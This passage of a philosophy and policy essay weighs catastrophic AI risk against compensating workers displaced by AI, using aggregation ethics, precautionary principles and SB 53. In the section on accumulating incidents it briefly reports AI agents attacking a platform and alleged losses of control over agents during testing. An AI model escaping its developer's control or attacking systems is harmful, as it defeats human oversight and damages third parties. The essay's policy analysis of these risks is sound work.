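On an ex ante view, each patient has a claim against near-certain death, and each inhabitant has a claim against a 1 in 2 million risk of death. If Arthur compares these claims in pairs, he should treat the patients. Voorhoeve's rule could still favour the research if the inhabitants' claims were relevant, but Curran argues that they are not. She imagines Harry, who sees a child choking across a road. To help, he must take a very small risk that an unseen car will hit him. It would be wrong for Harry not to help, so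 a claim to avoid a tiny risk of death is irrelevant to a claim against likely death.

Even an ex post view, which considers whether anyone will die, gives the research little support. The catastrophe either happens and kills all 100 million inhabitants or doesn't happen and kills no one, so there is no outcome in which 50 people die. Arthur can be almost certain that no one else will die if he treats the patients, so he can't justify letting them die by telling them he expected to save 50 others. Each inhabitant's ex post claim against death has only one two-millionth of its full strength. Curran concludes that all four views (ex ante or ex post, with limited aggregation or none) require Arthur to treat the patients.

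Arthur's case is an analogy for longtermism, and Curran's conclusion is about people in the far future, whose claims are weak because nobody today can do much to change any particular future person's prospects. She makes an exception for measures with predictable long-term effects, such as leaving money in trust. She also limits her argument to reasons of beneficence, so it doesn't address the reasons people have to pay for their own safety.

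Whether the argument also applies to people alive now depends on how much a measure reduces the risk to each of them. Governments can sometimes reduce near-term dangers by much more than Arthur could. Programme C cuts each inhabitant's risk by 1 in 2,000, a thousand times as much as Arthur's donation does. That figure is plausible, since Shulman and Thornley estimated that their package would cut each American's risk by about 1 in 1,800. A small grant for safety research would be more like Arthur's donation.

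Curran suspects that her argument would also rule out much of what societies now do to prepare for natural disasters. But she thinks a plausible moral theory should require saving the man on the track and at least permit work on catastrophic risk. She suggests that perhaps no theory can consistently do both.

### Comparing claims to J and C

In the running example, each displaced worker has an ex ante claim to J worth $100,000, and each inhabitant has a claim to C worth $6,500. Comparing claims in pairs, J wins. It would win even if C removed the danger entirely, because eliminating a 1 in 1,000 risk is worth only $13,000 per person. For one inhabitant's claim to match one worker's, C would have to cut the risk by about 1 in 130. (The workers would benefit from C too, and subtracting that benefit from their claim to J lowers the threshold to about 1 in 260.)

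Workers don't always come first on this view. If the starting risk were 10 percent, slightly below Evan Hubinger's estimate for the next decade, halving it would be worth around $650,000 to each person. That figure is very rough because it relies on the value of a statistical life, which is meant for much smaller risks, but it is far above $100,000. People who agree about the ethics can therefore disagree about the policy if they estimate the risk differently.

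Under Voorhoeve's rule, the answer depends on whether a $6,500 claim is relevant to a $100,000 claim. If it is, all 300 million claims to C count, and C wins by the same 195 to 1 as before. If it isn't, none of them count, and J wins.

Under Voorhoeve's test for relevance, the question here is whether someone may refuse to take a 1 in 2,000 risk of death, about what an average American runs on the roads in four years, to spare a stranger a $100,000 loss. Surely they may. Taking the risk would be generous, perhaps foolishly so, but hardly anyone would call it a duty. Harry's case differs because his risk is tiny and the child may die. So the inhabitants' claims look relevant, and on this reading of the rule C wins.

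The rule can still disagree with the total. Suppose that people may not refuse a cost of less than $1,000 when bearing it would spare a stranger a $100,000 loss. Claims to C would then become irrelevant if C cut the risk by less than 1 in 13,000, but C would still have the larger total until the reduction fell to about 1 in 390,000. Between those two figures, the rule favours the workers even though C has the larger total. The $1,000 cutoff is invented, and Voorhoeve's test doesn't provide an exact one.

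### Before anyone knows who will lose

The ex ante result also depends on when the government decides. In the example, the workers have already lost their jobs. Suppose instead that the government chooses years earlier, when people know that 100,000 of them will each lose $100,000 but not which ones. Each of the 300 million inhabitants then has a 1 in 3,000 chance of being among them, so J is worth about $33 to each person. C is worth $6,500 to each person, so choosing C is in everyone's interest.

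Now suppose forecasters narrow the losses down to 2 million people in a few exposed trades. Each has a 5 percent chance of displacement, so J is worth $5,000 to each of them, and even they would do better with C. Once the layoffs happen, 100,000 of them have claims worth $100,000 each, and the comparison favors J instead. The losses are the same throughout, and only people's knowledge of where they will fall has changed. On an ex post view, these workers' claims are worth $100,000 each from the start, because someone is certain to suffer each loss.

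Frick's ex ante view gives priority to identified victims in life-and-death cases too. Jones, this time a miner, is trapped underground. The money needed to rescue him could instead cut the risk of a fatal accident for 100 future miners from 3 percent to 1 percent, saving two lives in expectation. Frick would rescue Jones, because no other miner has nearly as strong a claim. With 1,000 future miners, the same reduction in risk would save 20 lives in expectation. Frick accepts that his view goes too far once enough lives are at stake, and proposes that general wellbeing should then override individual claims.

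Rüger regards this as an ad hoc repair. If another principle can take over whenever contractualism gives the wrong answer, contractualism adds little. Francis similarly worries that an unrestricted appeal to general wellbeing would again let enough headaches outweigh a death, as Seth Lazar pointed out, and that a version with the right restrictions would already be a theory of when to aggregate.

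Rüger also offers a case in which general wellbeing can't help. A villain has put 26 hostages in separate boxes, one of ordinary glass and 25 of heavy glass. He will either shoot at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or shoot at the other 25, leaving the people inside with minor but permanent disfigurements. Someone who can see that Zeta is in the ordinary box should tell the villain to shoot at the others. If the boxes are opaque, however, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. On Rüger's figures, shooting at that box then gives every hostage a higher expected wellbeing, 9.62 out of 10 compared with 9.52, so an ex ante contractualist must let the villain kill whoever is inside. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what is right.

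Steuwer takes a middle position, on which the strength of a person's claim depends on whether their fate is already settled, not on whether anyone can name them as the victim. A person with an undetected gene that makes a chemical fatal has a full claim against its release, while someone whom a truly random process might kill has a discounted one. It is hard to tell which description fits a worker whose employer has not yet decided whom to replace.

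### Dying together or separately

An ex post view does little to strengthen the case for Programme C, because everyone the programme protects would die in the same event. C has a 1,999 in 2,000 chance of making no difference to whether anyone dies. Each inhabitant's ex post claim against death is therefore discounted to 1/2,000 of its full strength, the same as their ex ante claim.

If the danger came instead from unreliable self-driving cars, and each inhabitant had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, the ex post claims would be far stronger. The death toll would almost certainly be within 2,000 of 300,000 without C, and within 2,000 of 150,000 with it. About 150,000 people would have almost undiscounted claims against death, each of which would outweigh the loss of $100,000. The comparison would clearly favor C, even though each person's risk and the expected number of deaths would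 be the same as in the original example.

Steuwer shows the same effect with three ways of putting 40 million Californians at risk. In each case, the alternative is that a Floridian named Bob Johnson loses a leg. Every Californian has a 1 in 40 million chance of dying, and the expected number of deaths is always one.

| Case | What could happen | Strongest ex post claim |
|---|---|---|
| Wheel | A giant roulette wheel kills exactly one person | Certain death |
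| Guns | A separate gun aimed at each person may fire | 63 percent chance of death |
| Gas | A gas probably does nothing but may kill everyone | 1 in 40 million chance of death |

On an ex post view, Bob should lose his leg to prevent Wheel. In Gas, his claim is much stronger than anyone else's, so the gas is permissible. Steuwer concludes that people who discount ex post claims in this way must give up the principle that equal expected losses deserve equal treatment. They also lose one of their main objections to the ex ante view, because they too will sometimes save an identified person but not a statistical one.

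Curran is willing to give up the principle. She thinks expected deaths matter only as a guide to what will probably happen, and in a case like Gas, probably nobody will die. *Why Contractualism Cannot Accept Equal Treatment for Equal Statistical Loss* also rejects the principle. It argues that contractualism is about justifying actions to actual people, so someone who will definitely suffer a loss should take priority over someone who may never be harmed. That would favour displaced workers, whose losses are real, over the victims of a catastrophe that will probably never happen.

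This would give a regulator strong reason to act on a technology that kills people one at a time, and much weaker reason to act on one that might kill the same expected number all at once. That is an awkward result for policy, because most people who worry about catastrophic risk think losing an entire country would be at least as bad as the same number of scattered deaths.

### Francis's defence of small risks

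Francis accepts that claims belong to individuals and that headaches can't outweigh a death, but he argues that small risks of death should still count against certain deaths. In his main case, 8 million New Yorkers face a 1 in 10,000 chance that they will all die, and 100 Texans face certain death. Protecting the New Yorkers saves 800 lives in expectation, but the usual ex ante and ex post views both favour the Texans.

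Francis's argument starts with a lottery that will randomly kill 800 of the 8 million New Yorkers. It would be wrong, he thinks, to let this happen to save one Californian called Ted, even though Ted faces certain death and each New Yorker faces only a 1 in 10,000 risk. The New Yorkers' claims must therefore be relevant to Ted's. Francis adds that the strength and relevance of someone's claim can't depend on how many other people share it, a principle he takes to be central to the separateness of persons. So a New Yorker's claim would be just as relevant if she were the only person in the lottery, or if everyone else would die along with her, as in the main case.

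Someone who thinks Ted should come first can reject the starting point, as Steuwer does. But it is hard to reject when 800 lives are at stake on one side and a single life on the other.

Francis builds this into a revised version of Voorhoeve's rule. A claim stays relevant or not depending on the worst harm the person might suffer, without any discount for probability. The expected loss determines how much the claim adds to the total and whether it can make other people's claims irrelevant. Each inhabitant in the example might die, which is worse than losing $100,000, so all 300 million claims to C stay relevant and the rule favors C.

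The revision also avoids a problem that Curran raised for judging relevance before discounting. A new flight path would save many passengers time but create a tiny risk that a plane will fall on the only inhabitant of a remote island. If relevance were judged before discounting, the islander would have a full claim against death, and no amount of time saved could justify the flights. For Francis, the islander's expected loss is too small to make the passengers' claims irrelevant.

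However, his view sets no lower limit on the risks that count. Steuwer objects with a case in which a rescuer can save only one of two people, and saving one of them requires an ambulance that puts a bystander at a tiny risk of death. If tiny risks of death always counted, the rescuer would have to save the other person, but Steuwer thinks such a trivial risk shouldn't decide who lives. A view without a lower limit is also exposed to the fanaticism problem if quadrillions of future people have claims.

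### Headaches and unnamed deaths

Joe Horton raises a more general problem for ex ante views, including Francis's. Suppose that either one randomly chosen Californian will die or everyone in Texas will get a migraine. Each Californian's risk is too small to make the migraines irrelevant, so with enough Texans these views imply that we should prevent the migraines. But people limit aggregation because they refuse to let someone die to spare others a headache. Horton thinks it would be bizarre to abandon that refusal just because the person who would die is unnamed.

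The opposite answer is also hard to accept. If a tiny risk to one person made migraines irrelevant, it would be wrong to drive to a pharmacy for aspirin, since every car journey slightly endangers pedestrians. But if that risk doesn't make migraines irrelevant, then by Francis's principle the same risk to each of millions of people doesn't either.

Francis replies that people already treat named and unnamed deaths differently, and that they may be right to. He estimates that pollution from making in-flight entertainment systems kills between 100 and 330 people a year, by multiplying the 3.3 million deaths that air pollution caused in 2015 by the industry's share of the world economy. Few people conclude that airlines should remove the screens. If the same factories leaked a chemical that was certain to kill several known people with a rare allergy, the case for closing them would seem much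 stronger. The example shows that Horton's combination of views is common. It is weaker evidence that the combination is justified, since people may tolerate the pollution deaths only because they never think about them.

### Priority for the worse off

Step 3 of Voorhoeve's rule gives extra weight to the claims of people who would be worse off without help. This seems to favour displaced workers, who may already be poor and whose losses are certain, even before counting any deaths that follow from job loss. On an ex post view, though, the worst-off people in the example are those a catastrophe would kill. Each of their claims is worth $6,500 after discounting and before any extra weight for priority, so it would need more than 15 times the priority weight of a worker's claim to be the stronger of the two. If the starting risk were much higher, everyone's prospects would be poor, and the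 case for extra weight would be stronger ex ante too. Curran allows that such considerations might strengthen future people's claims when the dangers they face are large.

Priority can matter more under Voorhoeve's rule than it does when harms are simply added up. In the sum, counting each displaced worker's dollars ten times left C's total almost 20 times as large as J's. Under Voorhoeve's rule, the same weighting raises a worker's claim to $1 million, about 150 times an inhabitant's, and a gap that wide might make the claims to C irrelevant. Under the test of self-concern, that depends on whether someone could still refuse to take a 1 in 2,000 risk of death to prevent a stranger's loss that is now as bad as losing a home and a livelihood together. Most people would probably say that someone could, though with less confidence than before.

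## The case for treating catastrophe as a limit on what may be traded

Adding up total harm and comparing individual claims both weigh deaths in a catastrophe against lost wages. On a third view, governments should first keep the chance of some outcomes below a ceiling, without weighing those outcomes against other harms, and then settle everything else, including help for displaced workers, by ordinary politics. Building codes work roughly like this. A landlord can't leave out the fire escape in return for a lower rent, but once the building is safe enough, landlord and tenant can agree on any rent.

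In the running example, the choice depends on the ceiling. If the ceiling is 1 in 500, the starting risk of 1 in 1,000 is already low enough, and the country is free to choose Programme J, even though C's expected benefit is 195 times as large. If the ceiling is 1 in 1,500, C has to come first, because only C brings the risk below it. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000, C comes first but isn't enough, and the government has to fund further safety measures before it helps the workers.

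### Losses that nobody can undo

The main reason for a limit is that ruin is permanent. In *Irreversibility*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2010) points out that every loss is irreversible in the sense that time only runs forwards, but he distinguishes two more useful meanings. A harm may be called irreversible because it removes options, which makes a precaution worth paying for if it keeps choices open. The term can also mean that the thing lost is unique and nothing else could replace it.

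A catastrophe that kills 300 million people can't be undone, and the dead can't be compensated. But a government that pauses AI research and later decides it was wrong can lift the pause, though some growth will have been delayed. It can also compensate displaced workers years later, though it may not do this well.

One reason to exempt catastrophe from pricing is that a large enough catastrophe would leave nobody to correct the mistake that led to it. A country that loses thousands of people a year on its roads still has doctors, courts and voters, and it can lower the speed limit if it decides the limit is too high. This is a better reason than permanence alone, since every death is permanent and governments put a price on small risks of death all the time.

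Small risks also add up. A society that runs a 1 percent risk of ruin every year has about a 60 percent chance of surviving for 50 years (0.99^50). In Charles Jones's model, the same yearly risk comes with 10 percent annual growth. After 50 years, consumption would be about 117 times its starting level if everyone survived, and about 71 times on average, counting extinction as zero. For as long as the risk continues, average consumption rises by nearly 9 percent a year, even as the chance of survival falls towards zero.

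Someone who favours totals can reply that this is a reason to calculate the risk of the whole sequence, which Jones does. That works if one decision-maker controls the sequence. If a hundred companies each create an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe, the combined chance is about 9.5 percent, yet each company may be able to show that its own benefits outweigh its own risk. A ceiling prevents this accumulation only if it applies to the combined risk, so somebody has to divide the permitted risk among the companies.

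### Worst-case rules

Philosophers and lawyers have mostly discussed limits of this kind as precautionary principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. Under the Rio Declaration of 1992, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone "cost-effective measures" against serious or irreversible environmental damage. The stronger Wingspread statement of 1998 calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, and requires those who want to go ahead to prove their case. The Rio wording allows ordinary weighing of costs, so only something closer to Wingspread would support such a limit.

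A more exact version is the maximin rule, which is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad. It needs no probabilities, but it can be absurdly cautious. Suppose one option yields either 7 or 6, and another yields either 15 or 5. Maximin selects the first option, even if the second has a 99 percent chance of yielding 15.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore limits maximin to cases that meet four conditions, which he adapted from John Rawls:

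1. Nobody can know how likely the outcomes are, or estimates are extremely insecure.
2. The decision-makers care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees.
3. The options that maximin rejects have unacceptable outcomes.
4. The outcomes are realistic, so that only credible threats count.

Gardiner's everyday example is insurance. Jonathan Aldred takes the second condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them.

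Advanced AI plausibly meets the first condition, since expert estimates of extinction risk differ by orders of magnitude. Whether it meets the fourth is disputed, but leading AI scientists are among those warning of extinction. The second is much harder to satisfy because, although a comfortable person may care little about becoming several times richer, someone with an incurable disease might care a great deal about medical advances from AI.

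Barnett and Scher (2025) come close to applying such a rule to AI in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that regards extinction as the likely result of building superintelligence soon. They want governments to build the technical and legal means to stop dangerous AI development worldwide, and eventually to halt it until researchers can justify continuing. They consider the risk unacceptable under each of the three alternatives they examine: a government-led American project, continued light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage one another's AI projects. But they rate the risk of losing control of AI under a halt as low, not zero, and the risk of locking in a bad political order as medium, so even their safest option doesn't guarantee the acceptable minimum that Gardiner's conditions require.

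The running example has the same problem. Programme C halves the chance of catastrophe but doesn't remove it, so the worst outcome under either programme is that everyone dies. Taken literally, maximin surprisingly favours J, because under J the workers at least get their money first.

Sven Ove Hansson's example of a dying lake, retold in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, has the same structure. Adding iron acetate might save the lake, might be unnecessary or might fail, and it would do some harm to animals that drink the water. Under maximin, it is better to leave the lake alone, because the worst outcome of adding iron acetate is that the lake dies anyway and the animals suffer too. Hansson accepts leaving the lake alone as the precautionary choice.

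A different rule, minimax regret, selects the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest. It recommends treating the lake and choosing Programme C, since a country that chose J could find that C would have saved everyone. But it would still recommend C if C had only a 1 in a trillion chance of working.

Maximin therefore assigns no value to partial safety measures, while minimax regret assigns far too much to nearly useless ones. A ceiling on the probability of catastrophe avoids both mistakes, but only by relying on the probabilities that Gardiner's first condition treats as unknowable. Still, regulators would need to know only whether the risk was above or below the ceiling, not its exact probability. If the ceiling were 1 in 10,000 and the lowest credible estimate were 1 in 1,000, the experts' disagreement wouldn't affect the decision.

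It also matters why someone gives special weight to the worst case. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* identifies two reasons. One is that people who can't put precise probabilities on outcomes should decide as if the odds were unfavourable. The other is that worse outcomes deserve extra attention even when the odds are known. Better forecasting would weaken the first reason but not the second. Only the second applies to the running example, because the example gives exact probabilities.

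Some writers doubt that one rule can do all this. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, argues that a few practices from navigation match people's intuitions about caution better than Gardiner's principle does. Hopster proposes a precautionary principle for climate decisions where cost-benefit analysis gives no answer. Such a principle would have a smaller role than a limit that always comes first, and it would leave Programme C to ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

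### How likely a danger must be

Gardiner's fourth condition excludes far-fetched threats, but it doesn't define how unlikely a threat must be before regulators may ignore it. The philosopher Price (2024), in *Big bang, low bar*, argues that the more disastrous a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to a 2023 editorial in *Nature*, which urged people to stop discussing an AI doomsday when AI already posed other risks.

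Price compares the people warning about AI with the engineers who advised against launching the space shuttle *Challenger* in 1986. Managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. NASA's management had aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure per launch, while engineers put the actual risk at about 1 in 100. Price thinks AI that could kill everyone should be much safer than that. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and he suggests that rate as a very crude upper bound on acceptable risk.

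He also argues that the two sides of the AI debate don't have equal burdens of proof. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to miss as few heart attacks as possible, whereas a criminal court accepts that some guilty people will go free to avoid convicting innocent ones. When wrongly dismissing a danger would be far worse than wrongly investigating it, the people who want to dismiss it need the stronger evidence.

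This is a good argument for taking catastrophic risk seriously, but most of it doesn't require a ceiling. If one danger is a thousand times as large as another but a thousandth as likely, the two already have equal expected harm. Price's main rule is about which risks deserve attention, and he thinks good AI policy should deal with short-term and long-term risks together.

His aviation figure does set an extremely strict ceiling. The risk in the running example starts at 10,000 times that limit and would still be 5,000 times the limit after Programme C. The figure also depends on what counts as a flight. If each release of a powerful model counts as one, a hundred releases a year would allow about a 1 in 100,000 chance of extinction annually. If the limit applies to a whole year, it is a hundred times stricter. In either case, it would be a very long time before the risk fell far enough for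 displaced workers to be helped.

Price considers the objection that a low enough bar would prohibit almost anything, since someone can always claim that a disaster is possible. He answers that regulators have to rely on experts to screen out silly claims, and that the probabilities people suggest for AI are far from tiny. Regulators could then dismiss the laboratory's offer to cut extinction risk by 1 in a trillion, unless a respected expert made it.

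### What the law treats as catastrophic

California, New York and the European Union all have laws that single out very large harms from AI.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | EU AI Act, systemic-risk rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status in December 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Duties began in August 2025 |
| Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, from one incident | Same | No number; significant effects on the EU market, health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole |
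| Models | Trained with more than 10^26 computing operations | Same | Presumed to qualify above 10^25 operations |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | Without undue delay |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

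The enacted text of SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers only incidents in which an AI model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. The final RAISE Act, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), uses the same definition. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original act in December 2025 and the amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

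Both state laws require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that SB 53 applies to about five to eight companies, and notes that the law replaced voluntary commitments with legal duties.

Federal policy may weaken these laws. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing agencies to challenge state AI laws they consider too burdensome, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) explains. SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it.

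These laws support only part of the case for a ceiling. They separate catastrophe from other harms, and companies can't escape their duties by showing that a model creates jobs. But neither state sets a maximum probability of catastrophe. Each large developer chooses and publishes its own thresholds. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 came closer, because it would have prohibited companies from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final version dropped that ban.

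None of the three laws lists job displacement among the harms it covers. The closest SB 53 comes to mentioning displaced workers is in a plan for a public computing cluster, which would give unions representing affected workers three of the 14 seats on an advisory body. The EU has separate rules for AI that employers use in hiring, promotion and dismissal, but these cover how software treats workers and applicants, not whether it replaces them. Mass unemployment might count as an effect on "society as a whole" under the EU's definition of systemic risk, but the wording leaves this unclear.

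### A billion dollars in wages

Under SB 53, the kind of harm can matter more than its size. If more than 10,000 workers each lost $100,000 because of AI, their losses would exceed the law's $1 billion threshold but still wouldn't qualify. Layoffs at many employers aren't a single incident, and replacing staff with software isn't one of the three kinds of conduct the law covers. Future wages probably aren't property either, since most American employers can dismiss staff at any time.

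Under SB 53, the size of a loss matters only if the harm is of a kind the law covers. The workers in Programme J lose $10 billion, ten times the threshold, but their loss doesn't qualify. If an unsupervised AI agent stole $1.1 billion from a bank, however, the theft would count as catastrophic even if insurers repaid all of it.

Irreversibility can't justify this difference, because stolen money is as replaceable as lost wages. A better justification is that a developer can be held responsible for a single incident involving its own model, whereas layoffs result from decisions by thousands of employers. That is a sensible reason to write the law this way, but it doesn't show that theft is worse than unemployment, or that regulators should deal with theft before they address the workers' losses.

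The threshold for deaths doesn't fit the argument from ruin very well either. Fifty-one deaths would be a terrible accident, but a country can recover from it. SB 53 also counts each incident separately, although the argument from repeated risk is about risk adding up over time. An earlier draft covered more, including a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

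California's lawsuit against OpenAI, filed in November, shows why the accumulation of smaller incidents matters. The suit concerns a July attack by about 700 AI agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the agents accessed five customer datasets, a far smaller harm than 50 deaths. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI acknowledged losing control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing. The state sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not require a catastrophe.

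### When caution is also dangerous

Sunstein's best-known objection to strong precautionary principles, made in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003), is that they rule out everything. Doing nothing can also lead to disaster, so a rule against creating risks forbids inaction as well as action. For example, a halt to AI research might prevent an AI catastrophe but delay a vaccine that would have stopped a pandemic.

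The objection works against a ceiling on AI risk alone. It is weaker against a ceiling on the chance of ruin from all causes, because the government would then count the pandemic too and reject a halt that made ruin more likely overall. If every option exceeds the ceiling, the natural rule is to choose the one with the lowest risk. But regulators would have to estimate how much a halt raises other dangers, which nobody knows precisely.

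Sunstein has also proposed his own, milder rule, the Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle. Under this rule, regulators would take special precautions against catastrophic worst cases even when they can't reliably estimate the probability. They would still consider the costs of the precautions and any new risks they create. The rule would probably favour Programme C, but because costs still count, it is closer to giving catastrophe extra weight than to setting a limit on what may be traded.

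### Where to put the ceiling

Critics also object that any ceiling is arbitrary. An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 deaths or serious injuries, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The final law lowered it to more than 50, and nothing about that number makes it the right one.

Speed limits are arbitrary in the same way, and they are still useful. Nobody can prove that 30 miles per hour is better than 31, but 30 is clearly better than 90 outside a school. The comparison is less reassuring for catastrophic risk because the plausible ceilings are much further apart. The country could fund Programme J under a ceiling of 1 in 500, but would have to postpone it more or less indefinitely under Price's ceiling of 1 in 10 million. Choosing the number therefore decides most of the dispute between the workers and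 everyone else, and it is hard to see how a government could choose it without considering what would be given up for safety.

A strict ceiling also lets tiny changes in risk override any economic loss. Suppose the chance of catastrophe exceeds the ceiling by 1 in a billion. Removing the excess would save 0.3 lives in expectation, worth about $4 million at $13 million per statistical life. A strict ceiling would put this ahead of Programme J's $10 billion. Once the risk was below the ceiling, a further cut of the same size would get no priority, although it would save as many lives.

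The obvious repair is to make the ceiling less strict, but a government that did this would again be weighing deaths against wages, at a higher price per death avoided. It could, for instance, pay ten times the usual price per expected death avoided while the risk is too high. The last one-in-a-billion reduction would then be worth about $39 million, and the workers would come first. Programme C would be worth $19.5 trillion and would easily be chosen over J.

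## The case for putting documented harms first

A strict ceiling on catastrophic risk could leave displaced workers waiting indefinitely for help. Many critics of AI companies would instead start with the harm AI has already done. Someone who has lost a job, or whose loan application a biased program rejected, has a claim today, while the victims of a future catastrophe may never exist. The people harmed so far tend to be poorer than those who worry about extinction, and officials hear less from them. Companies owe redress for harm they cause. When the same companies warn of catastrophe, they get to define what counts as AI safety, perhaps in a way that leaves out the people they have already harmed.

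The people who make this case disagree about how seriously to take catastrophic risk. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, argue that headlines about existential risk divert attention from immediate threats, but they recommend a "wide-angle lens" that takes both seriously. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, set out the position of AlgorithmWatch, a non-profit that investigates automated decisions. They take long-term risks seriously but object to making artificial general intelligence (hypothetical AI with general cognitive abilities) the sole focus. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, is more hostile, writing that whatever the executives believe, talk of extinction is a "highly convenient way to not address the already known harms". *Humanity in the Age of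 AI* (2025) goes furthest, arguing that claims of existential risk lack empirical support and that governments should redirect their efforts to observable harms. Ethan Mollick, by contrast, worries about both kinds of harm, and told Mills that he wants policies that encourage companies to use AI to help workers, not replace them.

Putting documented harms first would not necessarily make displaced workers the priority. Job loss is central for Mollick, and *Humanity in the Age of AI* lists it among the harms that deserve more attention. Jecker and colleagues give more space to bias, misinformation and privacy. They discuss AI replacing creative workers but seem more concerned about the loss of human culture than about artists' wages.

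### Victims who already exist

Jecker and colleagues argue that an AI catastrophe does not wrong people who never come into existence because of it. Loi and colleagues object that multiplying even a 1 percent chance of extinction by endless future generations makes it outweigh every present concern. Both objections apply to longtermism but not to Programme C, which protects people already alive.

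Loi and colleagues have a better objection to the probabilities, which is that forecasts of general AI are personal judgments collected from experts, whereas the odds of a coin toss come from repeated trials. This is a stronger reason to distrust a precise figure such as 1 in 1,000 than to treat the risk as zero, and a government might respond to the uncertainty by being more cautious.

Concern for people whom officials seldom hear from is harder to dismiss. Jecker and colleagues cite a 2019 review of 84 sets of AI ethics principles and guidelines, in which African and South American countries were not represented. They also report that an average American household can generate a data point every six seconds, while the average household in Mozambique, where about 90 percent of people lack internet access, generates none. This gap complicates the case for starting with documented harms, because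 the people with the least data may be the last to have their losses documented.

Always dealing with documented harms first would also postpone work on catastrophic risk forever, because some documented harm will always remain. This mirrors the problem with a very strict ceiling. Jecker and colleagues avoid it by asking for attention to both documented harms and catastrophic risk, which in practice means giving existing victims extra weight or a guaranteed share of the budget. Extra weight alone may not be enough, since even a tenfold weighting of workers' dollars left J's total far below C's.

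Jecker and colleagues also find it odd to halt AI because of existential risk while doing little about nuclear weapons, climate change or drug-resistant infections. A government could resolve that inconsistency by doing more about all four dangers. Jecker and colleagues point out that AI has helped researchers discover two new antibiotics. Losing such discoveries would be a real drawback of a halt, but their comparison of AI's risks and benefits relies partly on a 2008 book that said AI was not an imminent global catastrophic risk, written long before warnings like Evan Hubinger's.

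### What companies owe

The argument from redress works even if catastrophe is the larger harm. A driver who injures a cyclist owes that cyclist compensation, and can't settle the debt by giving the money to a road safety charity that would prevent more injuries. Loi and colleagues raise a related objection to frameworks in which benefits elsewhere can simply outweigh a violation of someone's basic rights.

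If companies owe displaced workers redress, Programmes J and C need not compete for the same money. The companies could pay the $10 billion for J, and the government could spend its own money on C. This argument may be the most useful part of the case for putting documented harms first, because it supports helping the workers without requiring anyone to think catastrophe is unlikely.

It is hard to show that the companies owe compensation. If a hospital's software recommends worse treatment for patients because of their race, someone has plainly wronged them, but an employer that replaces its bookkeepers with software has usually broken no law. Sterri and Skjelbred's *Automation and Its Discontents* describes a standard assumption in business ethics that firms may replace workers with machines when it is profitable, as long as they follow basic procedures such as giving notice. It is also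 unclear whether the employer, the AI developer or the customers who benefit from lower prices should pay. A government could still tax the gains from automation to compensate the bookkeepers, but the reason would be that they deserve a share of those gains, whether or not anyone has wronged them.

### Who defines AI safety

The word "safety" has not always referred mainly to catastrophe. Wang (2024) points out in *Contesting AI Safety* that the White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights dealt with discrimination and bias under "safe and effective systems". In 2023, the heads of leading AI companies signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with the risks of pandemics and nuclear war.

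Jecker and colleagues see a conflict of interest when companies that profit from AI also guide the public debate about its ethics. Loi and colleagues explain why catastrophe might be a convenient subject for such companies. The companies keep their profits if AI remains under control, and profits no longer matter if everyone dies. Meanwhile, safety research lets them look responsible without answering for more immediate harms.

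That argument leaves out what governments might do to prevent the catastrophe. A pause on advanced research would cost AI companies money long before anyone knew whether the danger was real, and Sanders and Casar's planned ban on superintelligent AI would cost them more. Lennard herself acknowledges that AI stocks fell during September's alarm. The charge of convenience therefore applies more to a company that warns of extinction and offers to regulate itself than to one that asks for binding limits. In either case, a conflict of interest is a reason to check the warning against independent evidence, but it doesn't show that the warning is false.

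Some researchers would rather not divide the subject in two. At a Stanford workshop in November 2023, the philosopher Seth Lazar emphasised the value of a sociotechnical approach, which considers an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. The organisers brought AI safety researchers together with people who study fairness and accountability, according to Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024). *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that all efforts to prevent harm from AI should be judged on their merits, without arbitrary distinctions. This would help anyone whom a narrow definition of safety excludes. But it gives documented harms no priority, since a measure's merits presumably include how much harm it is likely to prevent.

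### The distraction argument

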